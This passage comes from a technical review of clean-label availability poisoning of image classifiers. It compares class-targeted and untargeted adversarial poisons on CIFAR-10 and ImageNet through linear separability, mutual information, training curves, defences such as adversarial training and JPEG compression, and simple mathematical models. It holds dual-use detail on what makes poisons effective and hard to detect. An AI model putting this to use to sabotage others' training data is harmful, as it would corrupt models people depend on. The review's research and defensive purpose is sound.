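### The perturbations inside the images

A victim network receives only the sum of an image and its perturbation, so the separability of the poisoned images is more relevant to training than that of the perturbations alone. The table shows the percentage of training examples that a linear classifier fitted in two studies. AP is the adversarial poison that Zhu and colleagues tested, but they did not specify whether it is targeted.

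| Study | Data | Perturbations alone | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Clean | – | 53.94 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Class-targeted poison | 100 | 62.40 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Autoregressive poison | 39.58 | 53.97 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Error-minimising noise | 100 | 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Clean | – | 47.99 |
| Zhu and colleagues | AP | 86.53 | 56.96 |
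| Zhu and colleagues | Autoregressive poison | 42.09 | 48.13 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error-minimising noise | 99.32 | 99.37 |

Class-targeted perturbations are perfectly separable on their own, but adding them to the images raises the linear fit by only about eight points over clean data. The perturbation changes each colour value by at most 8 levels, whereas two photographs can differ by up to 255, so the visible content makes the weak pattern hard for a linear classifier to detect. Error-minimising noise remains easy to separate even after it is added to the images. The class-targeted poison is therefore not a linear shortcut in the same sense, although it does more damage to a ResNet-18.

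The class-targeted poison's lower linear separability also makes it harder to detect. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes training a very simple network on a suspect dataset and flagging the dataset if the network fits more than about 70% of it. With a linear classifier, this test would flag error-minimising noise but miss the class-targeted poison, because the classifier fits only 62.40% of the poisoned data. The same paper recommends a two-layer network when random crops and flips break linear separability, and reports that simple networks of this kind detect all the major poisons it tested.

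Linear separability is also a poor predictor of how much a poison reduces accuracy. Across nine poisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the separability of the perturbations and 0.28 with that of the poisoned images.

The 86.53% for AP may help identify whether that poison is untargeted or class-targeted. It is closer to the 91.5% that Yu and colleagues found for untargeted perturbations than to the 100% that two groups found for class-targeted ones. However, the classifier in the 2026 study may simply fit perturbations less well, since it also fitted only 92.97% of another poison's perturbations, which the 2023 study found almost perfectly separable.

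Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 5.93% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for what appears to be a class-targeted poison, compared with 3.73% for AP. If AP is untargeted, these two results show no advantage for the class-targeted attack at 100 classes, although the laboratories trained their victim models differently.

### Removing the linear part

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also proposed orthogonal projection, a defence that exploits linear separability. The victim trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images. The classifier's weights give one direction in pixel space for each class, and the images are easiest to tell apart along these directions. The victim then removes these ten directions from every training image and trains an ordinary network on what remains.

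This defence raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37% on a poison with one random pattern per class, but only from 7.96% to 14.74% on the class-targeted poison. When the training data was clean, the projection lowered accuracy only from 94.37% to 90.16%. The linear classifier had not learned the planted feature in the class-targeted images, and its weights looked much like those of one trained on clean data.

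The linear part of the perturbations may still be harmful despite this failure. To test this, the poisoner, who has the clean images, could fit the ten directions to the perturbations, remove those directions from the poisoned images and train a new victim. If accuracy recovered, the linear part would be responsible for most of the damage; otherwise, the network would have to be using a nonlinear feature.

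### Which networks can use the feature

The class-targeted perturbations are easy to fit in isolation but hard for a linear classifier to find inside the images, so the poison might not harm simple networks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a two-layer fully connected network reached 55.78% accuracy after training on AP-poisoned images and 56.15% after training on clean ones, whereas a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.45% to 11.21% with AP. Error-minimising noise reduced even the two-layer network's accuracy to 32.50%.

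Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, arguing that a deep network amplifies small input changes from layer to layer. But only some of their victim networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, fell from 80.68% to 31.38% on AP, whereas a three-layer fully connected network lost only about one point. LeNet-5 has only two more layers, so convolution may matter at least as much as depth.

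A convolutional network can detect a fine texture anywhere in the image with one filter, while a fully connected network must learn it separately at every position. If the perturbations contain the texture of another class at varying positions, convolutional victims would be especially vulnerable. The crafting network was also convolutional, so its attack may exploit features that convolutional networks tend to share. Testing perturbations crafted on a fully connected network would help distinguish these explanations.

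### Poisoning a single class

Most of the evidence comes from fully poisoned datasets, but Zhu and colleagues also perturbed only the airplane images of CIFAR-10. With AP, a victim model correctly classified 0.2% of clean airplanes, compared with 95.9% after clean training. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 95.3%, slightly higher than after clean training. On CIFAR-100, perturbing one class lowered accuracy on that class from 88% to 3%.

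These results complicate the simplest version of the planted-feature argument. Suppose the attack adds cat features to the airplanes. The clean cats in the training set are still labeled "cat", so cat features alone cannot predict "airplane". Yet the network almost never classifies clean airplanes as airplanes, so it must rely on something that distinguishes a perturbed airplane from both a clean airplane and a clean cat. This could be an unusual combination, such as cat texture on an airplane, or cat features more exaggerated than those of natural cats. Networks trained on a fully poisoned dataset may use similar patterns in addition to ordinary wrong-class features.

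Poisoning a single class would also be useful for comparing untargeted and class-targeted attacks. If only airplanes are perturbed, no other class can share their targets, even when the untargeted attack pushes airplanes toward several wrong classes. By the feature-only formula, the untargeted poison's disadvantage should then disappear. If the class-targeted poison still did more damage at 4/255 or on ImageNet, its advantage would have to come from something other than shared targets, such as stronger features.

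### The mutual-information account

Linear separability explains the damage poorly, so Zhu and colleagues propose measuring the *mutual information* between the features that a victim network computes for a clean image and those it computes for the poisoned copy. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one set of features reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the two are independent.

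Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of features, so the clean features are projected onto one random direction and the poisoned features onto another, which gives a pair of numbers for each image. The mutual information of these pairs is estimated from a histogram and averaged over 2,000 pairs of directions. This is done separately for each class, and the results are averaged over the classes.

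For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimated mutual information was 0.7122 with clean data, 0.6747 with harmless random noise and 0.5871 with AP. Across ten kinds of perturbation, those that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.78). Three other estimation methods gave different values but a similar trend.

The correlation depends partly on which of the ten perturbations it includes. One is random noise, which hardly lowers accuracy, and another is MI-UE, a new poison that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information. Recalculated from their figures, the correlation is 0.70 without the noise and 0.57 when MI-UE is also removed. With only eight poisons left, 0.57 could easily be due to chance. Still, 0.70 is much higher than the correlations of 0.03 and 0.28 for linear separability on the same nine poisons.

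The account connects mutual information to how much the poisoned features vary within a class. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image, $Z'$ those of its poisoned copy and $Y$ the label. Within a class,

$$I(Z;Z'\mid Y)=H(Z'\mid Y)-H(Z'\mid Z,Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If all poisoned dogs have nearly the same features, $H(Z'\mid Y)$ is low, because the label almost determines the features. Those features then cannot reflect how one clean dog differs from another. For $d$ features with covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$ within the class, the first term is at most

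$$\tfrac12\log\big[(2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma_Y\big].$$

A smaller spread within the class therefore lowers this limit. Zhu and colleagues report that all the poisons they measured reduced both the covariance within classes and the mutual information.

A fixed label mapping would probably reduce this spread, because it moves all images of a class toward the features of the same target. The account could therefore explain the class-targeted poison's advantage, but Zhu and colleagues measured only one adversarial poison, AP, and none of the other studies discussed here measured the spread within classes under both attacks.

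Even a smaller spread would not guarantee lower mutual information, because the second term of the formula may differ between the untargeted and class-targeted attacks. Zhu and colleagues treat that term as constant when the poisoning method and the training procedure stay the same, but the two attacks are different methods.

### Does low mutual information cause the damage?

A victim's features depend on its training as well as on the poison, so low mutual information may result from the network's failure rather than cause it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to lower mutual information directly. Adding a mutual information penalty to error-minimising noise reduced the estimate from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same penalty reduced accuracy under AP only from 11.21% to 10.01%, but that accuracy was already low.

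The MI-UE poison offers further evidence that similarity within a class matters. It makes the features of images with the same label more alike and those of images with different labels less alike. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 9.95% accuracy. Removing the part of the objective that compares the directions of features raised accuracy to 51.65%.

Other results from the same study suggest that mutual information is an unreliable gauge, because similar reductions in it can accompany very different accuracies when the training method changes. Under standard training, error-minimising noise reduced mutual information by 0.0722 compared with clean data, and accuracy was 24.17%. Under adversarial training, AP reduced it by 0.0692, but accuracy was 82.70%. Under another defence, AP reduced it by 0.0804, and accuracy was 70.65%.

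Mutual information also does not distinguish missing information from misleading information. A low value can explain why a network fails to recognise cats, but not why it labels them as airplanes. MI-UE has the lowest mutual information of all the poisons but leaves accuracy almost exactly at chance, as a meaningless shortcut would, whereas class-targeted poisons can push accuracy clearly below chance.

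### High accuracy early in training

In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on their class-targeted poison for 100 epochs. Its accuracy on clean test images reached 57.3% around the eighth epoch, then fell to 8.15% by the end. This suggests that the planted feature was not the easiest pattern in the data, since the network should then have learned it first and never classified clean images well.

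When its accuracy peaked at 57.3%, the network must have been using visible content. The earlier formula for a mixture of recognition, planted features and guessing implies that it recognised at least 53% of the images correctly. It had therefore learned much about real dogs and cats before it came to rely on the planted features. The accuracy curve shows only when the planted features became dominant, so the network may have begun to learn them at the same time as the visible content.

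Among the other poisons in the experiment, how quickly the network learned the poison depended on the form of the pattern. With four coarse colour patches per class, accuracy never rose above 24.51%. With a random pattern that varies from pixel to pixel but is fixed for each class, accuracy peaked at 66.58% before falling to 11.64%. The random pattern contains no features of a wrong class, so poisons without such features can also be learned late. Convolutional networks may learn coarse patterns more easily than fine ones.

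For each of 25 poisons, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recorded when the training loss first fell below 0.5. Poisons whose loss fell sooner generally had lower peak accuracy. They recommend judging poisons by peak accuracy, because a victim who stops training at the right moment can keep the network from that peak. The class-targeted poison is seven times less effective when judged by peak accuracy than when judged by final accuracy.

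The class-targeted poison made with 250 steps of PGD led to lower final accuracy than the one made with 100 steps, but its peak accuracy was higher, at 57.3% compared with 45.02%. The two poisons were also made with different crafting networks.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence, since many practitioners already keep the network with the best validation accuracy. But the victim needs clean validation images to tell when accuracy on clean data peaks. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* describes a victim who sets aside part of the poisoned dataset for validation. Accuracy on those images stays high because they contain the planted features too, so the victim sees no reason to stop.

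Every poison that the 2022 study made with PGD alone was targeted. A matching curve for an untargeted PGD poison, at 4/255 or on ImageNet, could show whether models trained on it learn the planted features more slowly than models trained on targeted poisons, or never rely on them as heavily.

### Defences that leave the feature in place

Fowl and colleagues tested several defences against the class-targeted poison on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images. The figures for the defences are averages over five runs.

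| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 7.25 |
| Added random noise | 6.55 |
| Cutout | 8.11 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 |
| Mixup | 15.86 |
| Differentially private training | 24.61 |
| Adversarial training | 83.01 |

Cutout blanks out part of each training image. Its failure suggests that the planted feature is spread over much of the image, or at least that enough of it remains in the uncovered part. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, so the planted features stay associated with the matching labels. Differentially private training limits each example's influence and adds noise to the updates. It did somewhat better than the image alterations, but still left the network almost useless.

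The random noise had the same budget as the poison but did not help at all. A random change mostly cancels out when a network combines many pixels, so it hardly weakens a feature spread over the whole image. Only a change aimed against the feature can remove much of it within such a small budget.

The smoothing result is harder to interpret. Smoothing weakens fine patterns by averaging neighbouring pixels, but accuracy rose only to 11.94%, whereas JPEG compression raised it to 78.69% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. JPEG rounds weak components of an image to zero, including some coarser ones, while smoothing may leave a faint pattern that the network can still amplify. The JPEG result may therefore show that the planted feature is weak as well as fine. A stronger blur might also have restored more accuracy.

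Zhu and colleagues tested two defences designed for availability poisons against AP. One, based on image compression, restored accuracy to 82.50%, almost the same as the 82.71% it gave on clean data. The other trains the network on images with strong random alterations chosen to raise its loss. It reached only 70.65% on AP, compared with 93.28% on clean data, although it restored accuracy to more than 92% on three other poisons. AP's features thus seem to survive strong image alterations better than those of many other poisons.

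### Adversarial training

Adversarial training works so much better because the perturbations it trains against can be large enough to reach the clean image. If the poison moved every colour value by at most 8/255, the clean original lies within 8/255 of the poisoned image. A network that correctly classifies every image within that distance of its training images must also classify the clean originals correctly. Adversarial training does not achieve this perfectly, but it discourages the network from using any feature that a small perturbation can reverse.

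Most of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy even on clean data. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained 85.32% accuracy with adversarial training on the class-targeted poison and 87.16% with adversarial training on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 57.60% and 59.23%. Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean images.

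Zhu and colleagues varied the budget of adversarial training while keeping the poison's budget at 8/255. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, in percent.

| Training budget | Clean data | AP | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 11.21 | 24.17 | 17.41 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 22.48 | 52.81 | 92.45 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 88.14 | 84.29 | 89.81 |
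| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.48 | 85.42 | 87.09 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 82.70 | 84.57 | 84.54 |

AP still ruins the network at a defence budget of 2/255, but at 4/255 the network's accuracy is within two points of that of one trained on clean data. A larger budget only increases the accuracy lost to the defence. The autoregressive poison already loses its effect at 2/255, so AP's features are more robust, even though a linear classifier has difficulty finding either poison's features in the images.

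A simple calculation shows how a budget of 4/255 can defeat a perturbation twice as large. Suppose that the victim relies on one template for each class, and that in each perturbation 70% of the colour values move in the template's direction and 30% move against it. The net push along the template is then 40% of the perturbation's budget, or 3.2/255 per value, and an adversary that moves every value against the template can cancel it with a budget of the same size. Under these assumptions, the abrupt change between 2/255 and 4/255 means that a quarter to a half of the poison's budget goes into the shared pattern. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough illustration.

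If fixing the target makes the shared pattern stronger, removing the pattern should take a larger training budget for class-targeted poisons than for untargeted ones. Testing both at budgets between 1/255 and 4/255 would measure the difference, but the published results cover only AP.

### Victims that start from pretrained weights

All the victim models above started from random weights. In practice, many people fine-tune a network already trained on other images on their own data. *When Priors Backfire: On the Vulnerability of Unlearnable Examples to Pretraining* (2026) addresses this case.

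Evidence from randomly initialised networks suggests that the result should depend on how the victim uses the pretrained weights. If the victim retrains the whole network, the network starts with good features for visible content and may classify clean images well at first. But the ResNet-18 that reached 57.3% accuracy had also learned useful features, and it later failed anyway. Pretraining may protect a victim who trains briefly, but help less if training continues until the network fits the planted features.

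If the victim freezes the pretrained features and trains only a new last layer, random patterns should do little harm, because the frozen network has not learned to detect them. Class-targeted perturbations could do much more harm. In the 2022 experiments, they fooled networks trained on clean data for an average of 91.70% of images. If they also fool the pretrained network, the new last layer will learn to associate wrong-class features with the labels. An untargeted poison would make that association less consistent, so using a fixed target could matter more for a frozen network than for one trained from scratch.

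## What simple mathematical models predict

Real poisons differ in several ways at once, so experiments can rarely isolate the effect of a fixed target. In a mathematical model, we can vary the target alone, although the model leaves out most of what happens inside a deep network. Tao and colleagues analysed a two-class model that shows how reversed features push accuracy below chance, but comparing class-targeted and untargeted attacks requires at least three classes.

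### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tao and colleagues, an example is a list of $d+1$ numbers that belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability. The numbers vary independently around their class averages with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta).$$

The first number is a robust feature. It averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, so a small perturbation cannot reverse it. The other $d$ numbers are non-robust features, which average only $\eta$ and $-\eta$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the robust feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy and a single non-robust feature gives 50.4%, but 40,000 non-robust features together give 97.7%.

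The poisoner may change each number by up to $2\eta$ and leaves the labels correct. One attack moves the averages of the weak features from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so that they indicate the wrong class. This corresponds to P1, the perturbation toward a wrong class. The other attack strengthens the averages to $3y\eta$ and corresponds to P2, the perturbation toward the correct class. Tao and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is at most 1/3, so even a strengthened weak feature is no stronger than the robust one.

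The victim is the best possible classifier for the data it trains on. It multiplies each number by that feature's average in the training data, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. After the flip, the total is $x_1-\eta(x_2+\dots+x_{d+1})$. On clean examples of class $+1$, this total has mean $1-d\eta^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}$. The victim's accuracy on clean data is therefore

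$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The same calculation gives $\Phi\big(\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}/\sigma\big)$ without a poison and $\Phi\big((1+3d\eta^2)/(\sigma\sqrt{1+9d\eta^2})\big)$ after strengthening. The table gives these accuracies in percent for $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$.

| Weak features ($d$) | No poison | Strengthened to $3\eta$ | Flipped to $-\eta$ |
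|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 |
| 40,000 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 9.0 |

Theorem 2 in the paper states that, for every positive $\eta$, both attacks increase the victim's errors on clean data, and flipping increases them more.

When $d\eta^2$ exceeds 1, the weak features together outweigh the robust one, and a victim trained on the flipped data misclassifies most clean examples. It still fits its poisoned training data as well as an unpoisoned classifier fits clean data, with 98.7% accuracy at $d=40{,}000$, because the flip only mirrors the weak features. Similarly, the victim models in Fowl and colleagues' experiments fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly but failed on the clean originals.

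Accuracy in this model depends sharply on the poisoner's budget. With half the budget, $\varepsilon=\eta$, the poisoner can erase the weak features but not reverse them, and the victim keeps 84.1% accuracy no matter how many weak features there are. At $\varepsilon=1.5\eta$ and $d=40{,}000$, accuracy is already down to 24%.

The model ranks P1 and P2 correctly but badly underestimates the damage from P2. In the model, strengthening the weak features never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the values of $d$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$, whereas P2 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 33 points. The victim classifier in the model gives the weak features somewhat too much weight but still uses the robust feature. A real network may largely stop learning other features once the exaggerated ones fit the training data.

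Tao and colleagues also use the model to explain why adversarial training helps. If a linear victim is trained against perturbations of size $2\eta$ on the flipped data, the optimal classifier ignores every weak feature. Its accuracy on clean data is then 84.1% for any $d$, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary victim at $d=40{,}000$. It cannot reach the 98.7% of an unpoisoned classifier because the weak features it ignores contain useful information.

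### Why two classes are not enough

With two classes, the untargeted and class-targeted attacks are equivalent, so the flip represents both. Theorem 2 therefore compares wrong-class features with right-class features and does not test whether a fixed target works better than a varying one.

The following extension to $K$ classes is an illustration, not a published result. Each class $k$ has a robust pattern $u_k$ and a non-robust pattern $v_k$, and a clean example of the class is their sum plus random noise. The patterns describe how a class differs from the average image, so the $v_k$ add up to zero. An attack on an example of class $y$ keeps $u_y$ and replaces $v_y$ with the target class's non-robust pattern.

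A fixed label mapping puts $v_{g(y)}$ on every example labelled $y$, so the average example with that label contains the target's pattern at full strength. If the attack instead picks a wrong class at random for each example, the average pattern under label $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}v_k=-\frac{v_y}{K-1}.$$

The patterns of the different targets nearly cancel, leaving a negative of the true class's own pattern at 1/9 of its original strength for $K=10$ and 1/999 for $K=1{,}000$. For $K=2$ nothing cancels, and the formula gives $-v_y$, which is Tao and colleagues' flip.

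If all the poisons share one target, every label comes with the same pattern, so the pattern gives the victim no information about the label. The victim can no longer use the non-robust features and has to rely on the robust ones, but the pattern does not mislead it. In the two-class example with 40,000 weak features, losing them this way would lower accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%, not to 9.0%.

### How strong the planted pattern must be

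A simple victim makes these differences easier to measure. Suppose that it scores each label by the dot product between the image and the average training example with that label, and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose also that the classes are all equally different from one another, that every robust pattern has squared length $r$, and that every non-robust pattern has squared length $s$. Let $A_{jc}$ be the attack matrix entry for class $j$ and target $c$, the share of class $j$ that the attack moves to $c$. If the attack always succeeds and spreads every class in the same way, then for a clean image of class $c$, label $j$ outscores the correct label on average when

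$$A_{jc}\,s>r.$$

With a fixed mapping, this share is 1 for the class whose examples received pattern $c$, so the non-robust pattern only has to be stronger than the robust one. The two-class model has the same threshold, $d\eta^2=1$. A smaller share requires a stronger non-robust pattern.

The poisoner may also have too small a budget to replace the pattern completely. If the attack moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way from $v_y$ to the target's pattern, some of the true class's pattern remains, and the condition becomes

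$$\big[\rho A_{jc}-(1-\rho)\big]\,s>r.$$

The left side is positive only if $\rho$ exceeds $1/(1+A_{jc})$, however strong the non-robust patterns are. The table compares several ways of choosing targets. The third column assumes complete replacement, and the last gives the fraction that $\rho$ must exceed.

| Where the images of a class go | Largest share $A_{jc}$ | $s/r$ must exceed | Fraction to exceed |
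|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed target | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 40% to one target, the rest evenly | 0.4 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Evenly over five targets | 0.2 | 5 | 83% |
| Random wrong class, $K=10$ | 0.111 | 9 | 90% |
| Random wrong class, $K=1{,}000$ | 0.001 | 999 | 99.9% |

The advantage of a fixed target over random ones should therefore grow with the number of classes. For attacks that reach only a few neighbouring classes, however, the advantage depends on the number of neighbours rather than the total number of classes.

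The last column may explain why, on CIFAR-10, the class-targeted poison was clearly better at 4/255 but the two poisons were about equal at 8/255. If a budget of 4/255 moved the features 60% of the way, that would be enough for a fixed target but not for an attack that sends 40% of a class to one target. At 8/255, both would succeed. The 60% is only an example, because nobody appears to have measured how far either budget moves the features of real images.

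A budget that large could also let an attack go beyond completely replacing the true class's pattern in the training images and reverse it. Like the weakened dog features discussed earlier, the reversed pattern could mislead the victim even with random targets. This effect cannot be equally strong on every dataset, because the class-targeted poison kept a large advantage on ImageNet at the same budget.

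### What the extension leaves out

The cancellation result depends on the assumption that the model averages the patterns it sees for each label. A deep network can learn several patterns for one label, just as it can learn that both black cats and white cats are cats. It could therefore learn that cat, horse and deer textures each go with the label "dog", even though these patterns nearly cancel on average. The extent to which classes share targets, which the feature-only accuracy calculation measures, would then matter more than cancellation.

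Random wrong targets also carry information that barely shows up in averages, since an example with the cat pattern never has the label "cat". A flexible network could learn to rule out "cat" whenever it detects that pattern, and would then misclassify every clean cat. But if the network used nothing else, ruling out one label would lower its cross-entropy loss by only $\ln\frac{K}{K-1}$, which is 0.105 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. With a fixed mapping, using the pattern can remove the entire loss from guessing, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Learning the pattern can therefore lower the loss much more under a fixed mapping, and this advantage grows with the number of classes.

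Results from real linear classifiers are another reason to be cautious about the calculation above. Zhu and colleagues report that linear classifiers trained on availability poisons still exceed 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks can fall to about 10%. The calculation works with a linear victim only because it takes non-robust features directly as inputs, whereas a network trained on photographs first has to extract them from the pixels.

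Real untargeted attacks favour similar classes, such as cat for dog, so their targets are not random either. Similar classes may share part of their non-robust patterns, so moving a dog to cat may change less than moving it to truck. The extension also treats all targets as equally easy to reach, so it cannot predict which label mapping is best.

### Theory of learning from perturbations

The models so far assume that an attack plants a pattern from another class. Two papers from the same group prove that this happens in certain small networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) analyses the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which each perturbed image is labelled with the attack's target class. The analysis assumes two classes and a network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on nearly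 orthogonal examples, meaning that their dot products are close to zero.

Under these assumptions, earlier work had shown that the trained network divides the two classes with a linear boundary. It assigns an input $z$ according to the sign of $\langle q,z\rangle$, where

$$q=\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k$$

is a weighted sum of the training examples with positive weights $\lambda_k$. The best attack on this boundary moves an example along $q$ or directly against it. Every perturbation is therefore a small copy of the whole training set, added with one sign for one class and the opposite sign for the other. This is a concrete version of the claim that perturbations contain class features.

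Let $t_n$ be the target label of example $n$. A new network trained on the perturbed examples with these labels assigns $z$ according to the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\|q\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's own positive weights. The first term comes from the visible content under the new labels, and the second from the perturbations. The second term always agrees with the original classifier. If the targets are random, the visible content largely cancels, and for most test inputs the perturbations decide the outcome once the training set is large enough.

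The theorems do not cover clean-label poisons directly, because they assume labels that match the direction of the perturbation. With two classes, however, Nakkiran's renaming argument closes the gap. If every target is the opposite class, swapping the names of the two classes restores all the original labels and turns the data into a clean-label poison. The swap also reverses the sign of the network's output, which gives

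$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\|q\|}.$$

The visible content now counts toward the correct class and the perturbations count against it, like the two terms of $1-d\eta^2$ in the Gaussian model. The poison succeeds when the second term, $d\eta^2$, is larger than the first.

The theory does not establish that the perturbations contribute more than the images. Kumano and colleagues find that when the targets follow from the original labels, increasing the amount of data makes both contributions grow at the same rate, so either could be larger. In an appendix, they argue that the perturbations contribute more if standard classifiers rely only on non-robust features. One step of that argument looks doubtful. They estimate that the images' contribution stays constant while the perturbations' contribution grows, but the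 images also contain those non-robust features, whose contribution should grow too.

Another weakness is that the proof assumes much smaller perturbations than practical attacks use. It requires lengths of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ examples with $d$ numbers each, whereas practical lengths are of order $\sqrt d$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the practical lengths are about 220 times larger.

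The same paper includes experiments with ten classes. The attack chose each image's target class either at random or as the next class in order, and each image was labeled with its target class. The table shows a new network's percentage accuracy on clean test images when the attack limited the change to each pixel.

| Dataset | Random targets | Next class as target |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 89.1 | 10.3 |
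| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 61.4 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 51.5 |

Random targets seem to work far better here, although the $K$-class illustration predicts the opposite for poisons. The results differ because of how the images are labeled. When each image carries its target label, the perturbation always matches the label, and random targets remove the competing link between the label and the visible content. But if each image keeps its original label, the visible content always matches the label, and random targets weaken the link between the label and the perturbation. The table is therefore not evidence that a poison works better with random targets.

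By the renaming argument, the last column predicts how well a class-targeted poison would work. A victim trained on the CIFAR-10 images with their original labels would assign 51.5% of clean images to the class the mapping pairs with them. On MNIST the figure would be only 10.3%, so the planted feature does not dominate on every dataset.

### Wider networks and ordinary data

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes several of these assumptions. It allows any data distribution, perturbation budget and training time, and uses an ordinary one-step gradient attack. However, it requires a hidden layer wide enough that training hardly changes its individual weights, a condition known as lazy training. It also still covers only two classes, and the labels are still the attack's targets.

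The perturbation of an example is again a weighted sum of the training examples, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of input values grows. The weights now depend on the example being perturbed, and training examples that resemble it get more weight. Two dog photographs can therefore receive different perturbations that contain the same class information, as in a real class-targeted poison. In the earlier theory, every example receives the same perturbation up to its sign.

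Kumano and colleagues then prove that the new network agrees with the original classifier on any input that lies far enough from two approximate decision boundaries, one for each network, and on the same side of both. More values per input always make the distance conditions easier to satisfy, while a larger budget, more examples or longer training help only up to a point. The general versions of the theorems allow any choice of target labels, including the opposite class for every example. The renaming argument turns that choice into a clean-label poison. On inputs that meet the conditions, the poisoned victim would then predict the opposite class from the classifier trained on clean data.

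These networks are shallow, and the proof covers only features that are sums of raw training images. Deep networks also learn textures and shapes that can appear anywhere in an image, and adversarial attacks probably exploit those too. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A theory of the class-targeted attack's advantage would also need at least three classes.
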